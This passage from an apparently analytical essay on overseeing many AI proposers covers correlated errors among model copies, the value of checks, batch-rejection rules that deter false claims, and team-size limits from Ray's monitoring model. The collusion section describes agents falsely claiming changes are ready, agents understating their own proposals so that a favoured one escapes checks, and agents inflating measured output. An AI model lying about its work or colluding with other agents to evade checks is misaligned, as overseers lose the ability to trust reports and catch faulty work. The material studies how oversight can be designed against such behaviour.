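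These simulations had only three to five possible situations and three to nine actions, and they assumed that the user made the best use of the advice. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, a follow-up by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), considers many users who want different things. If each provider can tailor its model to each user, competition still serves everyone well. If each provider must offer all users the same model, some equilibria are uninformative, as in Innocenti's model.

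### Copies of one model

Ten copies of one model may offer the overseer little more choice than one copy, because they tend to succeed and fail together. Suppose she receives five proposals, each with a 30 percent chance of being sound. Compare five independent proposals with five copies that, 80 percent of the time, are either all sound or all unsound:

| | Independent proposals | Copies |
|---|---|---|
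| Chance that at least one of the five is sound | 83% | 41% |
| Chance that another is sound, after a check finds one sound | 30% | 86% |
| Chance that another is sound, after a check finds one unsound | 30% | 6% |

Adding four proposals raises the overseer's chance of having at least one sound proposal to approve by 53 percentage points if the added proposals are independent, but by only 11 if they are copies.

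However, she learns much more from a check when the proposals are copies. Suppose she can approve all five, and each sound proposal does 1 unit of good while each unsound one does 1 unit of harm. Without a check, she should reject them all. If the proposals are independent, she can check one and approve it if it is sound, which is worth 0.3 on average. If they are copies, a good result justifies approving all five, so the check is worth about 1.16. She should therefore spread her checks across different models and methods before checking a second copy of the same one.

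Using different models doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and more accurate models did so more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds signs that GPT and Claude models share some confident errors, although the comparison covers only 46 questions.

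In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Adding proposers made it more likely that at least one had the right answer, but voting didn't reliably identify it. An overseer who could check the competing answers would find the right one more often than an overseer who counted votes.

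The overseer can also use what copies have in common to deter false claims. Suppose a software team receives 100 changes from copies of one model, of which 30 are sound. The team can make ten perfect checks and has no penalty beyond rejecting changes. If it rejects only the changes that fail a check, the model gets about 93 approvals by claiming that all 100 are ready. If the team instead rejects the whole batch whenever a check exposes a false claim, an honest model gets 30 approvals. Adding one false claim lowers that to 21 on average, because the claim has a 10/31 chance of being checked. If the model lies about all 70 unsound changes, it gets almost none. The penalty for lying is the loss of approvals for sound work, as in Carroll and Egorov's rule for a report with several claims.

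But this deters lying only if training rewards the model for the total number of approvals. A copy rewarded only for its own change still gains by lying, because its false claim has a 68 percent chance of escaping the checks if the others are honest. The rule is also harsh on honest mistakes. If five of 35 claims are sincere but wrong, the team has an 84 percent chance of finding at least one of them and throwing out the 30 sound changes as well. After a failed check, I would examine the other copies' work and reject the whole batch only if all of it shares the flaw.

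### Collusion and team size

Agents that coordinate can remove the benefit of adding proposers, even if their proposals are independent. Suppose ten proposers want one of them to win and would rather avoid a check. Under the favored-agent mechanism, the other nine can claim that their proposals are worthless, so the favored one wins unchecked. The overseer's average payoff then falls from 0.829 to 0.5. If she always checks the highest claim instead, the group can't avoid the check, and her average payoff when everyone is honest is almost the same as under the favored-agent mechanism.

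The group might still want to push through one particular proposal, and the other nine agents could understate the value of their own proposals to help it. The overseer can limit the damage by approving nothing worth less than, say, 0.8. Ten honest proposers will have at least one proposal that good 89 percent of the time. She can also bring in an agent from outside the group. In the model of Hajiaghayi and colleagues, the second-best agent has to come from outside because ten agents that act together are effectively one agent. An overseer should count the groups that act independently, which may be far fewer than the agents in her queue.

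In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) considers agents that cooperate openly on a shared task. The overseer sees only a noisy measure of the team's total output and bases each agent's reward on it. Ray assumes that the noise grows faster than the team, so rewards depend more on luck in a larger team. The agents dislike risk, so the overseer has to weaken their incentives as she adds members.

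If the variance of the noise grows with the square of the team's size *n*, the team's value is proportional to *n*/(1 + *an*²), where *a* rises with the noise, the agents' dislike of risk and the cost of their effort. With *a* = 0.01, the best team has ten agents. A team of twenty is worth a fifth less than a team of ten, and the same as a team of five. If the noise variance quadruples, the overseer should cut the team from ten to five and leave the strength of the incentives unchanged.

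Ray also adds a supervising agent that can reduce the noise at a cost, and finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. The supervisor needs an incentive too, so its reward depends on the team's measured output. The model covers only how hard agents work. If agents could also inflate measured output, a supervisor whose reward rose with it would have little reason to object.

The limit on team size follows from the assumption about noise, which Ray does not test on real agents. The assumption seems plausible when many agents edit the same program and nobody can tell which agent caused a fault. It fits separate proposals less well, since the overseer can check each one on its own.
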